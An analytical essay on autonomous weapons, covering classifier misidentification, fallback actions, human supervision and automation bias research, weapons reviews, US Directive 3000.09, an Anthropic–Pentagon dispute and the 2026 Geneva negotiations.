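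The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that an autonomous weapon should be compared with a real human soldier, not a perfect one. Soldiers shoot from fear, anger or a wish for revenge, and they sometimes fire first because waiting could get them killed. A robot has none of these motives, and an army can accept losing it. By this argument, if a robot would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same situation, more civilians will die if the army refuses to use it.

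Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each intended attack against the laws of war and block any that would break them. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, summarised the case in a 2013 report that Rešlová reprints. He noted that human conduct is "not always a very high standard", and that if machines could comply with the law better than people, there might even be an obligation to use them.

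The argument is strongest for deliberate crimes and for shots fired in panic. It is weaker for misidentification, because a governor relies on the labels it receives. If the classifier has labelled a harvester as a tank, the governor will check whether the law permits an attack on a tank and find that it does. The comparison can also favour either software or people. Software that acted on the correct altitude data would have had a better chance of sparing Iran Air 655, but a person with a full picture of the airspace would probably have spared the Tornado.

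Critics also object to comparing averages, because copies of the same weapon can all make the same mistake. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) warns that a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and that many weapons of the same type could fail at once.

Suppose 1,000 soldiers each face one difficult decision and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking a civilian by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, they will make about ten, and very rarely more than 20. Suppose an army replaces them with 1,000 drones that run the same software, and there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the software has a flaw that would make every drone attack a civilian by mistake in this situation. The drones would pass Arkin's test because they would make five mistakes on average, but there is a 0.5 per cent chance that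 they would make 1,000.

Real cases would be less extreme, since soldiers share training and orders, and no two drones see exactly the same scene. An army might also reasonably prefer the lower average. But it should know which kind of risk it is accepting, and it can't learn that from comparing error rates alone.

Shared software also has an advantage, because engineers can correct every copy at once. But an army has to notice and understand the error first, and stop using the weapon until it is fixed. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a second friendly aircraft only ten days after the first. Commanders had put launchers on standby after the first incident, and according to Hawley, an order to take them off standby triggered the second launch.

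### Rates that nobody can calculate

Even for the Patriot, the most thoroughly investigated of these weapons, the error rate depends on what one counts. Two of its 11 firing engagements in Iraq, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. Ding also counts the F-16 incident, in which the battery never fired, and gets three out of 12, or 25 per cent. As a share of the 41,000 coalition sorties, the two shootdowns are about 0.005 per cent.

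None of these figures shows how often the software misclassified an aircraft, because they leave out aircraft it labelled as missiles when nobody fired. Ding writes that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often, but gives no count. The Defense Science Board published only a short summary, and its full report is classified. Central Command took more than 20 months to release even a summary about the F/A-18.

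The record also depends on what investigators choose to examine. The 153-page official report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times, but Ding found no mention of RCA, the company that developed Aegis. A researcher who relied on the report would attribute almost everything to the crew.

There is no public count of autonomous attacks by drones with trained classifiers, or of false engagements by these drones. If journalists confirmed ten cases in which such drones attacked civilian objects, the rate would be 1 per cent out of 1,000 autonomous attacks but 0.01 per cent out of 100,000. Both figures would be ten times too low if only one case in ten became public. The share that becomes public probably varies from place to place, because a strike on a city petrol station is more likely to have witnesses than one on a farm track near the front.

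Armies may not have these numbers themselves. If a drone has no communications link and explodes on its target, it cannot send back a picture of what it hit. The people who launched it will not know whether it hit a tank unless another aircraft was watching or someone later inspects the site.

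## Withholding fire and human supervision

When a weapon's software registers uncertainty, by giving a low confidence score or flagging an input as unfamiliar, the weapon can hold fire and keep searching, observe the object for longer, return to its launch point, disarm or destroy itself, or refer the decision to a person instead of attacking. Engineers have to choose between these fallback actions before launch, and each has drawbacks.

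### What the fallback actions cost

Holding fire does little harm if the object is a combine harvester, but a tank left intact may shell the soldiers the drone was supposed to protect.

Observing for longer drains the battery and gives the enemy more time to shoot the drone down. Suppose a drone can fly for 40 minutes and its search area is 15 minutes from the launch point. It can spend 10 minutes there if it has to come back, or 25 if it doesn't. Observing for longer helps mainly with data uncertainty, since a warm smudge may become recognisable as a lorry when the drone gets closer. It helps less with model uncertainty, because a closer look at a harvester gives the classifier sharper images of something that wasn't in its training data. The score for "tank" may even rise.

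Returning saves the munition, but only if the drone can land and its crew can safely handle a live warhead. If the drone can't return and lands intact elsewhere, a farmer may find the warhead, or the enemy may recover the classifier and search it for weaknesses. In *AI in Weapons*, Scholz and Galliott consider landmines much less of a problem if they are in clearly marked zones and destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. A drone could do the same, but the army would lose the weapon, and debris from an explosion in the air could injure people below.

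A drone hunting tanks can usually withhold fire or wait for a person to decide, because it or another drone may find the tank again. A missile defence system often can't wait, because the delay may use up its only chance to stop the missile. A missile travelling at one kilometre per second arrives 30 seconds after radar detects it 30 kilometres away.

The harm that could result from holding fire also affects how certain an identification must be before a weapon fires. Suppose a missile would kill 100 people in a barracks, but the object on the radar may instead be a friendly jet with a crew of two. Firing leads to fewer deaths on average if the chance that the object is a missile is above 2/102, or about 2 per cent. If the object may instead be an airliner with 290 people on board, the chance has to be above 290/390, or about 74 per cent. "When unsure, hold fire" is therefore a reasonable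 default for the drone, but no single default suits the missile defence, because the right one depends on what else is in the air.

### Refusing an ordered attack

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) propose a weapon that can override an order to attack. People choose the target, and software on the weapon checks the target area for protected symbols such as the red cross, protected places such as hospitals, and signs of surrender. If the software recognises one that the planners did not expect, the weapon takes a preset failsafe action instead of attacking. One of their examples is a guided bomb aimed at a railway bridge just as a passenger train arrives.

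A short list of prohibitions is less ambitious than Arkin's ethical governor, but Galliott and Scholz think it leaves less room for software to make fatal errors.

Suppose an army orders 1,000 attacks, and 20 of the target areas contain an unexpected protected object. If the software recognises 15 of these objects, it prevents 15 wrongful attacks. If it also wrongly reports a protected object in 1 per cent of the other 980 areas, the army loses about 10 lawful attacks, which most people would probably accept in exchange.

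In the remaining five areas, the software does not recognise the protected object, so the attack goes ahead as it would have without the software. The weapon fires by default, even when an object is unfamiliar. Galliott and Scholz write that the weapon will not act against protected persons or infrastructure, but this is true only of those it recognises. It may fail to recognise an ambulance whose red cross is covered in mud. Most civilians carry no protective symbol, and a civilian going about ordinary work, such as a farmer driving a harvester, is not making a gesture of surrender that the software could detect.

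The list of protected things is therefore as incomplete as a classifier's list of targets. Adding this check to a drone that chooses its own targets would stop it from attacking a tank parked beside a marked hospital, but not from attacking a harvester that its classifier scored 0.93 for "tank".

Galliott and Scholz consider attempts to deceive the software, including the experiment with stickers on stop signs. They point out that when other researchers repeated it with software that first finds the sign in the picture and then classifies it, the software made no mistakes. This weakens the evidence from one experiment, but it does little to show whether software would recognize an ambulance that is simply dirty. Fighters may also misuse the red cross to protect themselves. Planners who suspect this of a building could set the weapon to expect the symbol there and attack anyway. If they were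 wrong, the software would not protect the people inside.

### An alarm for unfamiliar objects

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich proposes a different default, in which the system stops when it encounters something unfamiliar. In an interview reported in *Making AI Safe in an Unpredictable World* (Creighton, 2018), he describes a detector that gives each object an anomaly score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm, takes a preset safety action and requests human help.

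The threshold is hard to set without examples of every unfamiliar object. Dietterich's team sets it using labelled images of familiar objects, an unlabelled sample from the place of use, and an estimate of how much of that sample is unfamiliar. Suppose reconnaissance footage shows 10,000 objects, of which 2 per cent, or 200, are unfamiliar. The labelled images show that 95 per cent of familiar objects fall below a given threshold, so about 9,310 of the 9,800 familiar objects in the footage should do so. If 9,316 objects in the footage fall below it, about six of them must be unfamiliar. The detector would then miss 3 per cent of the unfamiliar objects, and engineers could lower the threshold until the detector missed only 1 per cent. Overestimating the unfamiliar share is safer than underestimating it, because it makes the threshold stricter than necessary.

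The method needs a lot of data because it relies on a small difference between two large numbers. The number of familiar objects below the threshold would typically vary by about 20 by chance, far more than the six. With a million objects, the estimate would be about 600 missed out of 20,000, and it would typically vary by about 200.

The team's paper, *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (2018), also assumes that the unfamiliar objects come from a well-defined distribution. An enemy who keeps inventing new disguises breaks that assumption. According to the paper, there is little alternative to collecting more data or accepting more false alarms when one undetected object could be a serious threat. Even if a detector works as promised and finds 99 per cent of 200 unfamiliar objects, it misses two.

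When a system detects an unfamiliar object, it has to do something safe. Dietterich's general advice is to remove energy from the system, as when a self-driving car slows down and pulls over. But he notes that stopping is not always safest. If the unfamiliar object is a blanket of snow on an icy road, braking may cause a collision. For a weapon, holding fire fits his advice well, but switching off a drone's motors above a street does not, because the drone would fall.

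At the time of the interview, his team planned to have software look ahead along its intended path and take the safety action if the path led to an unfamiliar situation. A drone could then turn back before it reached the town, while it still had enough battery to get home.

### A correct answer without good grounds

*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) applies the philosophy of knowledge to these weapons. In the traditional account, someone knows something only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Devitt gives the example of a soldier who correctly concludes that a person is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating them. The organisation also treats fighters, so the soldier is right partly by luck.

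A drone can be right in the same way. If it labels a tank correctly because of the tank's flat metal sides, it would have given the same answer for a harvester. Devitt discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's condition that a person would not believe something if it were false. For the drone, the condition is that it would not have answered "tank" if the object had been something else. Testers have to check this by showing it things that look like tanks but aren't, because counting how many tanks it recognises can't tell them.

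Devitt also describes a drone that can normally confirm a target through its own image recognition, a human operator and intelligence reports. If an enemy cuts its links, only the image recognition remains. Devitt argues that this may not be enough justification and that the drone may have to withdraw, even though its camera and classifier work as well as before.

Suppose, for illustration, that image recognition mistakes 10 of every 100 buses for targets, and that the other two checks together catch nine of those ten errors. The drone then attacks one bus in 100 when its links work. If it loses the links, and the two checks with them, it attacks ten, but its confidence scores are the same in both cases.

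A rule against attacking without a link to a human supervisor is more practical than most, because a drone can detect a lost link far more easily than an unfamiliar object. Engineers could program the drone to keep navigating without the link but not to attack. Devitt supports a similar division, with a stricter standard of knowledge for lethal action than for steering. But an enemy could then use a jammer to send every drone home, which gives an army a strong reason to leave the rule out.

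### How people respond to a machine's identification

Researchers call it automation bias when people rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion when they reject its advice despite evidence that they should use it.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile, judging by its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested.

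The predicted rate at which people switched answers after AI advice rose from 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Background combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. People who got every practice aircraft wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time, while those who got them all right switched 18 per cent of the time. These rates do not measure automation bias directly, because switching to a correct answer is a good use of advice.

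In a later study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in 2025, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They analysed only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right, against 9.0 per cent for the public. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following it, against 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

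Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, but this probably exaggerates their distrust. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, one would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to count rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. Cadets who kept a correct first answer after receiving matching advice would then count as having rejected that advice.

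The result for wrong advice is encouraging, but the two surveys took place three years apart, and the researchers can't tell whether training caused the difference. The result also comes from rounds in which people could see the answer for themselves. The experiment didn't test whether people notice a danger when the machine gives no warning.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, although this description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Trusting a tested system more is sensible if the tests covered the object in view. But the same habit would lead an officer to trust a vetted classifier too much when it encounters a harvester that no test included. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is constantly accurate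 than when its accuracy varies. A supervisor who has watched a drone identify 99 tanks correctly may therefore be poorly prepared for it to misidentify a harvester.

### Whether displayed uncertainty helps

If people trust a machine too much, showing them how unsure it is seems a natural remedy. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, which describes software for identifying distant targets, says such software must convey its uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to users.

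Some experiments support this. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) asked 445 people online to make predictions about individuals, such as whether a student would pass a course. Some received no help, some saw an AI's prediction, and some saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. The last group made the most accurate decisions, and their confidence best matched their accuracy. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people who saw an AI's confidence levels relied on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong.

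Marusich and colleagues measured the AI's uncertainty by making 100 slightly altered copies of each case and looking at how much its answers varied. Before showing this measure to anyone, they checked that it was good by using the correct answers, which no weapon has. They write that the method would be "reckless and naive" without those answers. Their experiment therefore shows that people can use good uncertainty estimates. For unfamiliar objects, however, the estimates are often bad.

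Bad estimates may also affect people's judgement. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence moves towards the confidence an AI displays. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people felt surer of their decisions when the AI was more certain, and explaining its uncertainty did not change how confident they were overall. A drone that displays 0.93 for a harvester could therefore make its supervisor more confident.

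Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) ran the experiment closest to combat, reported in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*. They recruited 36 active-duty US soldiers and analysed data from 29. In virtual reality, a figure in friendly, enemy or blended camouflage walked towards the soldiers from 50 or 75 metres away. The soldiers saw either a plain box around the figure or a box with a changing estimate of the threat, shown as a bar or a row of ten dots.

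The estimates had little effect on the overall error rate, but they changed how soldiers judged distant figures in unblended camouflage. With the plain box, about 18 per cent of their "enemy" answers were wrong, compared with 38 per cent of their "friendly" answers, which suggests they were careful about calling someone an enemy. With the dots, the rates were 33 and 37 per cent, so most of that caution had disappeared. The sample is small and the uncertainty ranges for 18 and 33 per cent overlap, so the true change could be much smaller. A programming error also delayed the appearance of distant figures by about a second. Still, armies have reason to test such displays for wrongful attacks separately from other errors.

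### What a human in the loop can prevent

People often answer concerns about autonomous weapons by saying that a human will be in the loop, meaning that a person will take part in the decision to attack. How much this helps depends on when the person becomes involved.

Suppose a drone comes across 100 civilian vehicles that its classifier labels as tanks. It fires on the 60 that score above its firing threshold and refers the other 40 to a supervisor, who judges nine out of ten correctly. The supervisor saves 36, and the drone hits 64. Even a perfect supervisor would save only 40, because the drone doesn't refer the errors it makes with high confidence. If the drone needed approval for every attack, a supervisor with 90% accuracy would review all 100 vehicles and save 90.

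The supervisor must also be able to see something that the classifier missed. This is easy with a clear picture of a harvester, which almost anyone would recognise, so people are well suited to resolving model uncertainty. They are much less useful for a smudge on a heat sensor, because they see the same smudge. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study with this pattern. Confidence scores changed which recommendations people accepted but did not improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. The paper also describes work in which hedged wording made people accept fewer answers but did not improve their accuracy.

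A person supervising a machine can even make its decisions worse. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people got 37.0 per cent of answers right alone and 49.8 per cent after seeing an AI's answer. Adding explanations did not improve their accuracy (48.8 per cent) but raised their confidence. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, so if it performed as usual, they would have done much better by always following it. The study was small (its statistics imply about 27 participants) and did not involve weapons, but it is a reason to measure how well the person and the machine perform together instead of assuming that the person only removes errors.

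Human supervisors also have limited time. In the laboratory example, a detector rejected 67 of 1,000 objects, most of them familiar. One person could manage that many referrals from a single drone. If they supervised 20 drones that each came across 1,000 objects an hour, they would receive 1,340 referrals an hour, or one every 2.7 seconds. A missile defence crew may have only one object to judge, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide and little information beyond what the system displayed.

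Finally, an enemy can jam the link. If the weapon needs permission to attack, jamming prevents the attack, and the drone can withdraw as Devitt suggests. If it attacks unless someone stops it, like a Patriot in automatic mode, the supervisor can no longer intervene and the attack goes ahead. An army that loses many attacks to jamming will be tempted to stop requiring permission and let its weapons attack unless someone stops them. The supervisor's screen might look the same after that change, but nobody could stop an attack on a harvester while the link was jammed.

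## Rules that states have adopted or proposed

Unless a rule forbids it, an army can let its drones attack without an operator's permission when an enemy jams the communication link. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but states have a general duty to review new weapons, and the United States has a policy on autonomy in weapons. In September 2026, government experts in Geneva agreed on elements of a possible future instrument. Whether these measures protect a civilian such as a farmer on a combine harvester depends on what they make people do before launching a drone.

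### Legal reviews under Article 36

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own reviews and does not have to publish them. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

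The words "some or all circumstances" suit a classifier because they let reviewers approve a weapon for one setting and reject it for another. Reviewers could approve the tank-hunting drone for empty desert and reject it for farmland at harvest time. To do so, they would need the same separate test results and list of gaps that a commander needs. Reviewers normally judge a weapon by its expected use. Anyone planning to fly the drone over farmland in August should expect harvesters, so the review would cover them, but it wouldn't cover an improvised vehicle that hasn't been built yet.

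The software also changes after a review. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* looks to the law on cyber weapons, which also change after their first review, for guidance on when a learning system should be reviewed again. The Geneva experts' December 2025 draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), asked states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

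Retraining Maven's software to recognise tanks in snow would clearly have counted as a significant change. Small updates are harder to judge. If each of 20 updates changes 1 per cent of a classifier's answers, none looks important, but together they could change up to 20 per cent. The experts did not settle the question. In a September 2026 meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France listed reviews of modified systems among the points missing from the final text, and the United States said the experts had needed more time to agree on when and how to review modifications.

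### US Directive 3000.09

The US defence department's policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and replaced on 25 January 2023. Sari (2026) cites the 2023 version. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What is appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve every attack.

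The directive is more specific about testing than Article 36. Developers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic operating environments and against opponents who adapt to it. The testing must reflect how serious an unintended attack would be. After a change to the software, testers must check that safety features have not got worse. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request input from an operator.

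A realistic test of a drone meant for farmland should include harvesters, but the test can only be as realistic as the testers' idea of the operating environment. The rule about stopping or asking works when a drone runs over time or strays from its area, because software can usually check the time and the drone's position. The rule doesn't help when the software gives a harvester a score of 0.93 for being a tank.

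Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before forces receive them. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or overwhelming attack are exempt. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver is a weakness, because urgent needs tend to arise early in a war, when training data are most out of date. The department can also rewrite the directive without any other state's consent, because it is only a policy.

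### Anthropic and the defence department

Companies that supply software can also set limits. In February 2026 the defence department and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, publicly disputed two restrictions that barred the department from using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power such weapons, and that supplying them would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not reject the weapons in principle, and he offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable.

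The department replied that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but it insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March 2026, and the first court rulings that spring were mixed.

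The argument about reliability is strong for a general-purpose model that nobody has tested as part of a particular weapon. It should weaken as test results improve, even though better results would not necessarily make it easier to predict how the model will handle unseen inputs. A blanket refusal also covers uses with little risk to civilians, such as shooting down missiles far out at sea.

The department's position has a different gap. Whether a use is lawful depends partly on how the model will respond to unfamiliar objects, and neither the department nor its supplier can judge that risk alone. The supplier knows more about the training data, while the department knows where it will send the weapon. Under a contract that allows every lawful use, the department must find out what the training data omitted, but it may have no right to see those data.

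### The elements agreed in Geneva

The Geneva talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. It has separate protocols for particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Supporters of new rules want to add one on autonomous weapons. The Convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

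The experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026. Their task was to agree on elements of an instrument without deciding whether it would be a treaty or something weaker. They adopted the elements, which are not binding, by consensus on 4 September 2026. The chair had stopped the clock that evening, according to a United Nations transcript, so reports such as Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* date the agreement to 5 September.

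Delegations were still changing the text in the last hours. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States were among those insisting on changes. The final version dropped references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It kept a characterization of autonomous weapons, the need for human control and judgement, and restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law.

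#### Which weapons count

The December draft covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. On 4 September the chair stated for the record that the final wording applies to systems based on what they can do, regardless of their main function or their designers' purpose. A weapon used only to destroy objects, without killing anyone, is still covered.

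This characterization covers the drone with three categories, because the drone itself selects which object to attack as a tank. But it leaves out some attacks on a "specific group of targets" that people have already chosen, such as a particular formation. According to a United Nations transcript of the debate, Ireland called this a loophole, because an operator's assessment of the targets becomes less accurate the longer the weapon operates and the further it travels. Bangladesh preferred the phrase "a group of specific targets", which would make clear that a person had chosen each of them.

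Suppose a commander identifies a column of eight tanks, and the drone needs 40 minutes to reach it. By then the column has moved on, and a harvester has turned onto the same road. The classifier still has to identify the tanks, and it can mistake the harvester for one, as it could in an open search. If the attack falls under the exception, the ordinary laws of war still protect the farmer, but the new safeguards may not.

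#### Effects that people can anticipate and limit

The December draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the laws of war require in the circumstances. The ICRC found the same prohibition in the July 2026 draft and called it essential. The prohibition probably survived the final week, since the chair did not mention it when he described his main changes on 3 September and Human Rights Watch does not list it among the final cuts.

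This element comes closest to addressing unseen inputs, but much depends on how precisely people must anticipate the effects. A sensible reading would require commanders to know what kinds of object they are likely to find in the area, and whether anyone has tested the weapon on them. A stricter reading, under which they had to foresee the classifier's response to every object, would rule out trained classifiers entirely, and if a good average error rate were enough, the prohibition would add almost nothing.

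On that reading, a commander who has no test results for farm machinery could not send the drone over farmland at harvest time, though he could send it over the same fields in January if nothing else there was untested. He would only need to recognise that he could not predict the harvester's score.

#### Human judgement and control

According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the draft text under discussion on 4 September still included a responsible chain of command, limits on the scale of an operation, an assurance that only people could change the weapon's targets and mission parameters, and a way to deactivate the weapon.

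A way to deactivate the drone would help a farmer only if somebody noticed the mistake before the strike and still had a working link. The December draft allowed self-destruction or self-deactivation instead. Either would stop a lost drone from searching for targets indefinitely, but would not correct a wrong identification made in the first minute.

The restriction on changing mission parameters is useful partly because it could prevent a weapon from reinforcing its own errors. The December draft mentioned changes through machine learning during a mission. Suppose a drone uses its own confident answers as correct labels and keeps learning from them in flight. After mistaking one harvester for a tank, it will be more likely to misidentify the next one, and its software will no longer be the version that testers examined. France later listed this restriction among the points missing from the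 agreed text, even though Turkey had commented on a paragraph about mission parameters a few hours before the adoption.

The chair told delegates afterwards that the adopted text specifies how people exercise control and judgement. Panama regretted that the text lacked practical guidance on applying control and judgement. Both may be right, since a text can list some measures and still leave armies to work out what they involve.

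#### Testing, predictability and reliability

The ICRC wanted to keep the July draft's requirement to test weapons in "realistic and variable operational environments". The word "variable" matters because a test on one proving ground in one season can be realistic and still leave out most of what the weapon will encounter. The December draft referred to realistic simulations, which have the same limits as synthetic training images. In a United Nations transcript, a delegate asks the experts to put the word "realistic" back into the paragraph, so at least one version must have omitted it. France also wanted more work on the technical side of testing.

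The July draft required a weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. In a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair acknowledged that some delegations objected that these words had no agreed meaning in the laws of war. He tried adding explanations of the terms, but the final text left them out.

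For unseen inputs, losing the predictability requirement is worse than losing the reliability requirement, because a good test score alone could have met the latter. A predictability requirement would have made people ask what the drone does outside its test set. If nobody knew, they would have had to run more tests or keep the drone away from places where it would meet unfamiliar inputs.

According to the chair, the remaining requirement is that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. He had already softened the wording on 3 September, from requiring that people understand these things to requiring only that they be able to, because it is difficult to ensure that people understand something. A manufacturer could arguably comply by supplying a test report which shows that no trials included farm machinery, even if the commander never reads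 it.

The December draft also asked states to reduce unintended bias, including bias in data sets. For the drone, this could mean training data that covers buses seen from above as thoroughly as tanks. Armenia's delegate welcomed safeguards against bias in the 3 September version.

### Limits on area, time, number and type of target

Under the December draft, states were to make sure that people could anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting its types of target, its area and duration of operation, and the number of attacks it can make. People can set these limits without knowing how the classifier works, which is a practical advantage over a detector of unseen inputs.

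Limiting the search area reduces the expected number of wrongful attacks. Suppose farmland contains one unfamiliar civilian object for every five square kilometres, and the drone would attack one in ten such objects. A search of 100 square kilometres would cover 20 of them and lead to two wrongful attacks on average. If the commander cuts the area to 10 square kilometres, the average falls to 0.2, or one wrongful attack every five missions.

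But if the army flies ten of these smaller missions to cover the same ground, the average is back to two. If tanks and civilian objects are spread evenly, a smaller area doesn't change how many farmers the army endangers for each tank it destroys. The improvement comes from choosing the area well. People can study 10 square kilometres much more closely than 100, and can pick a valley that has tanks but no farms.

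A time limit keeps that study from going out of date. If reconnaissance finds an area empty of civilians, and civilian vehicles then enter it at random, one every two hours on average, the chance that none has entered is 78 per cent after half an hour and 14 per cent after four hours. These figures illustrate Ireland's point about operators' assessments. Even a very short mission does not reduce the risk to a harvester that reconnaissance missed because it was standing under trees.

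Limiting the number of attacks caps the damage but doesn't make the first attack more likely to be right. The cap also has to apply to the whole operation rather than to each drone, because drones that share a flaw could each make a wrongful attack. A better rule would pause the operation after the first few strikes until someone had seen what they hit.

A limit on target types relies on the classifier's labels, as Arkin's ethical governor does, so it does not protect a harvester that the drone labels as a tank. But it does help when the permitted targets are hard to confuse with anything civilian, such as the air defence radars that the Harpy finds by their signals.

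All four limits reduce how often a weapon meets something unfamiliar, or how much harm follows. They work best together, in a small area that people have recently checked. They also depend on the weapon staying within them, and a drone that navigates by satellite may leave its permitted area if an enemy interferes with the signal.

### The ICRC's proposals on people and objects

The ICRC considers the elements a sufficient basis for negotiations but wants a future treaty to go further. In August 2026 it proposed two additions, both stricter than a general instruction to limit the type of target.

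The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that a person sets off by being present, coming near or making contact, as well as any whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers. It also expects the weapons to spread. Police forces might use them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort, and armed groups or criminals might acquire or modify them.

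The proposed ban would remove "person" from the categories that a drone may attack. This fits what is known about classifiers, since an image often doesn't show whether a person is a lawful target. The ban would not protect a farmer inside a harvester that the drone labels as a tank, because the target profile for a tank represents a vehicle.

The ban would also have a military drawback, because an army could not leave an autonomous weapon to stop infantry from crossing a minefield or attacking a remote post, even where civilians had left long before. Someone who believes that commanders can reliably find such places will think the ban goes too far. The ICRC would presumably answer that weapons do not stay in the places people buy them for, and its argument about misuse and proliferation is the best support for a complete ban.

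The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the July draft did not, and the ICRC asked for it to be restored. It would prohibit using autonomous drones to search for and attack warehouses, bridges or buses. The rule would have prohibited the target profile of the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 if that profile included fuel tanks, but it would not have prevented the strike if the classifier mistook the fuel tanks for something military.

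An army that followed this rule could not use autonomous weapons against fighters who mount guns on ordinary pickup trucks, even when the guns are in plain view. Its enemies could exploit this. The army could still attack the trucks with weapons that people aim, so the rule would hamper it most where jamming prevents remote control.

### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the September meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons with AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further prohibitions or restrictions. It added that autonomous weapons could reduce the humanitarian harm of war, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep them under human control. The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters, and sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement. At the September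 meeting it proposed more work on how existing law applies, as well as voluntary exchanges about state practice.

Turkey joined the consensus on condition that the elements created no new legal obligations. It is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it did not want wording taken from existing treaties to bind it indirectly. It opposes using the experts' work as a step towards a treaty. It also stated that the text should not require anyone to share source code or training data sets.

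That last condition is especially important for unseen inputs, because training data are the best evidence of what a classifier has not seen, and outsiders who can't inspect them have to rely on a state's own account. States have a reason for secrecy, since an enemy who knows the gaps in the data can exploit them. A treaty could still require a state to give its own commanders a list of the gaps without having to show it to anyone else.

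The voluntary exchanges that the United States suggests could also help. If one army learns that its drones attack harvesters, other armies that use similar software would benefit from knowing. But states will be least willing to report the errors that reveal possible violations of the law or a weakness that an enemy could exploit.

Austria argued that states need legal clarity and should avoid many different national interpretations. National manuals already differ on how much doubt should prevent an attack, so two allied armies could buy the same drone and set different thresholds, each believing its own to be lawful. The drafts would not have solved this, since they set no common standard of doubt. In a joint statement (Human Rights Watch, 2026), Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, urge states to act before autonomous weapons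 become entrenched in military practice.

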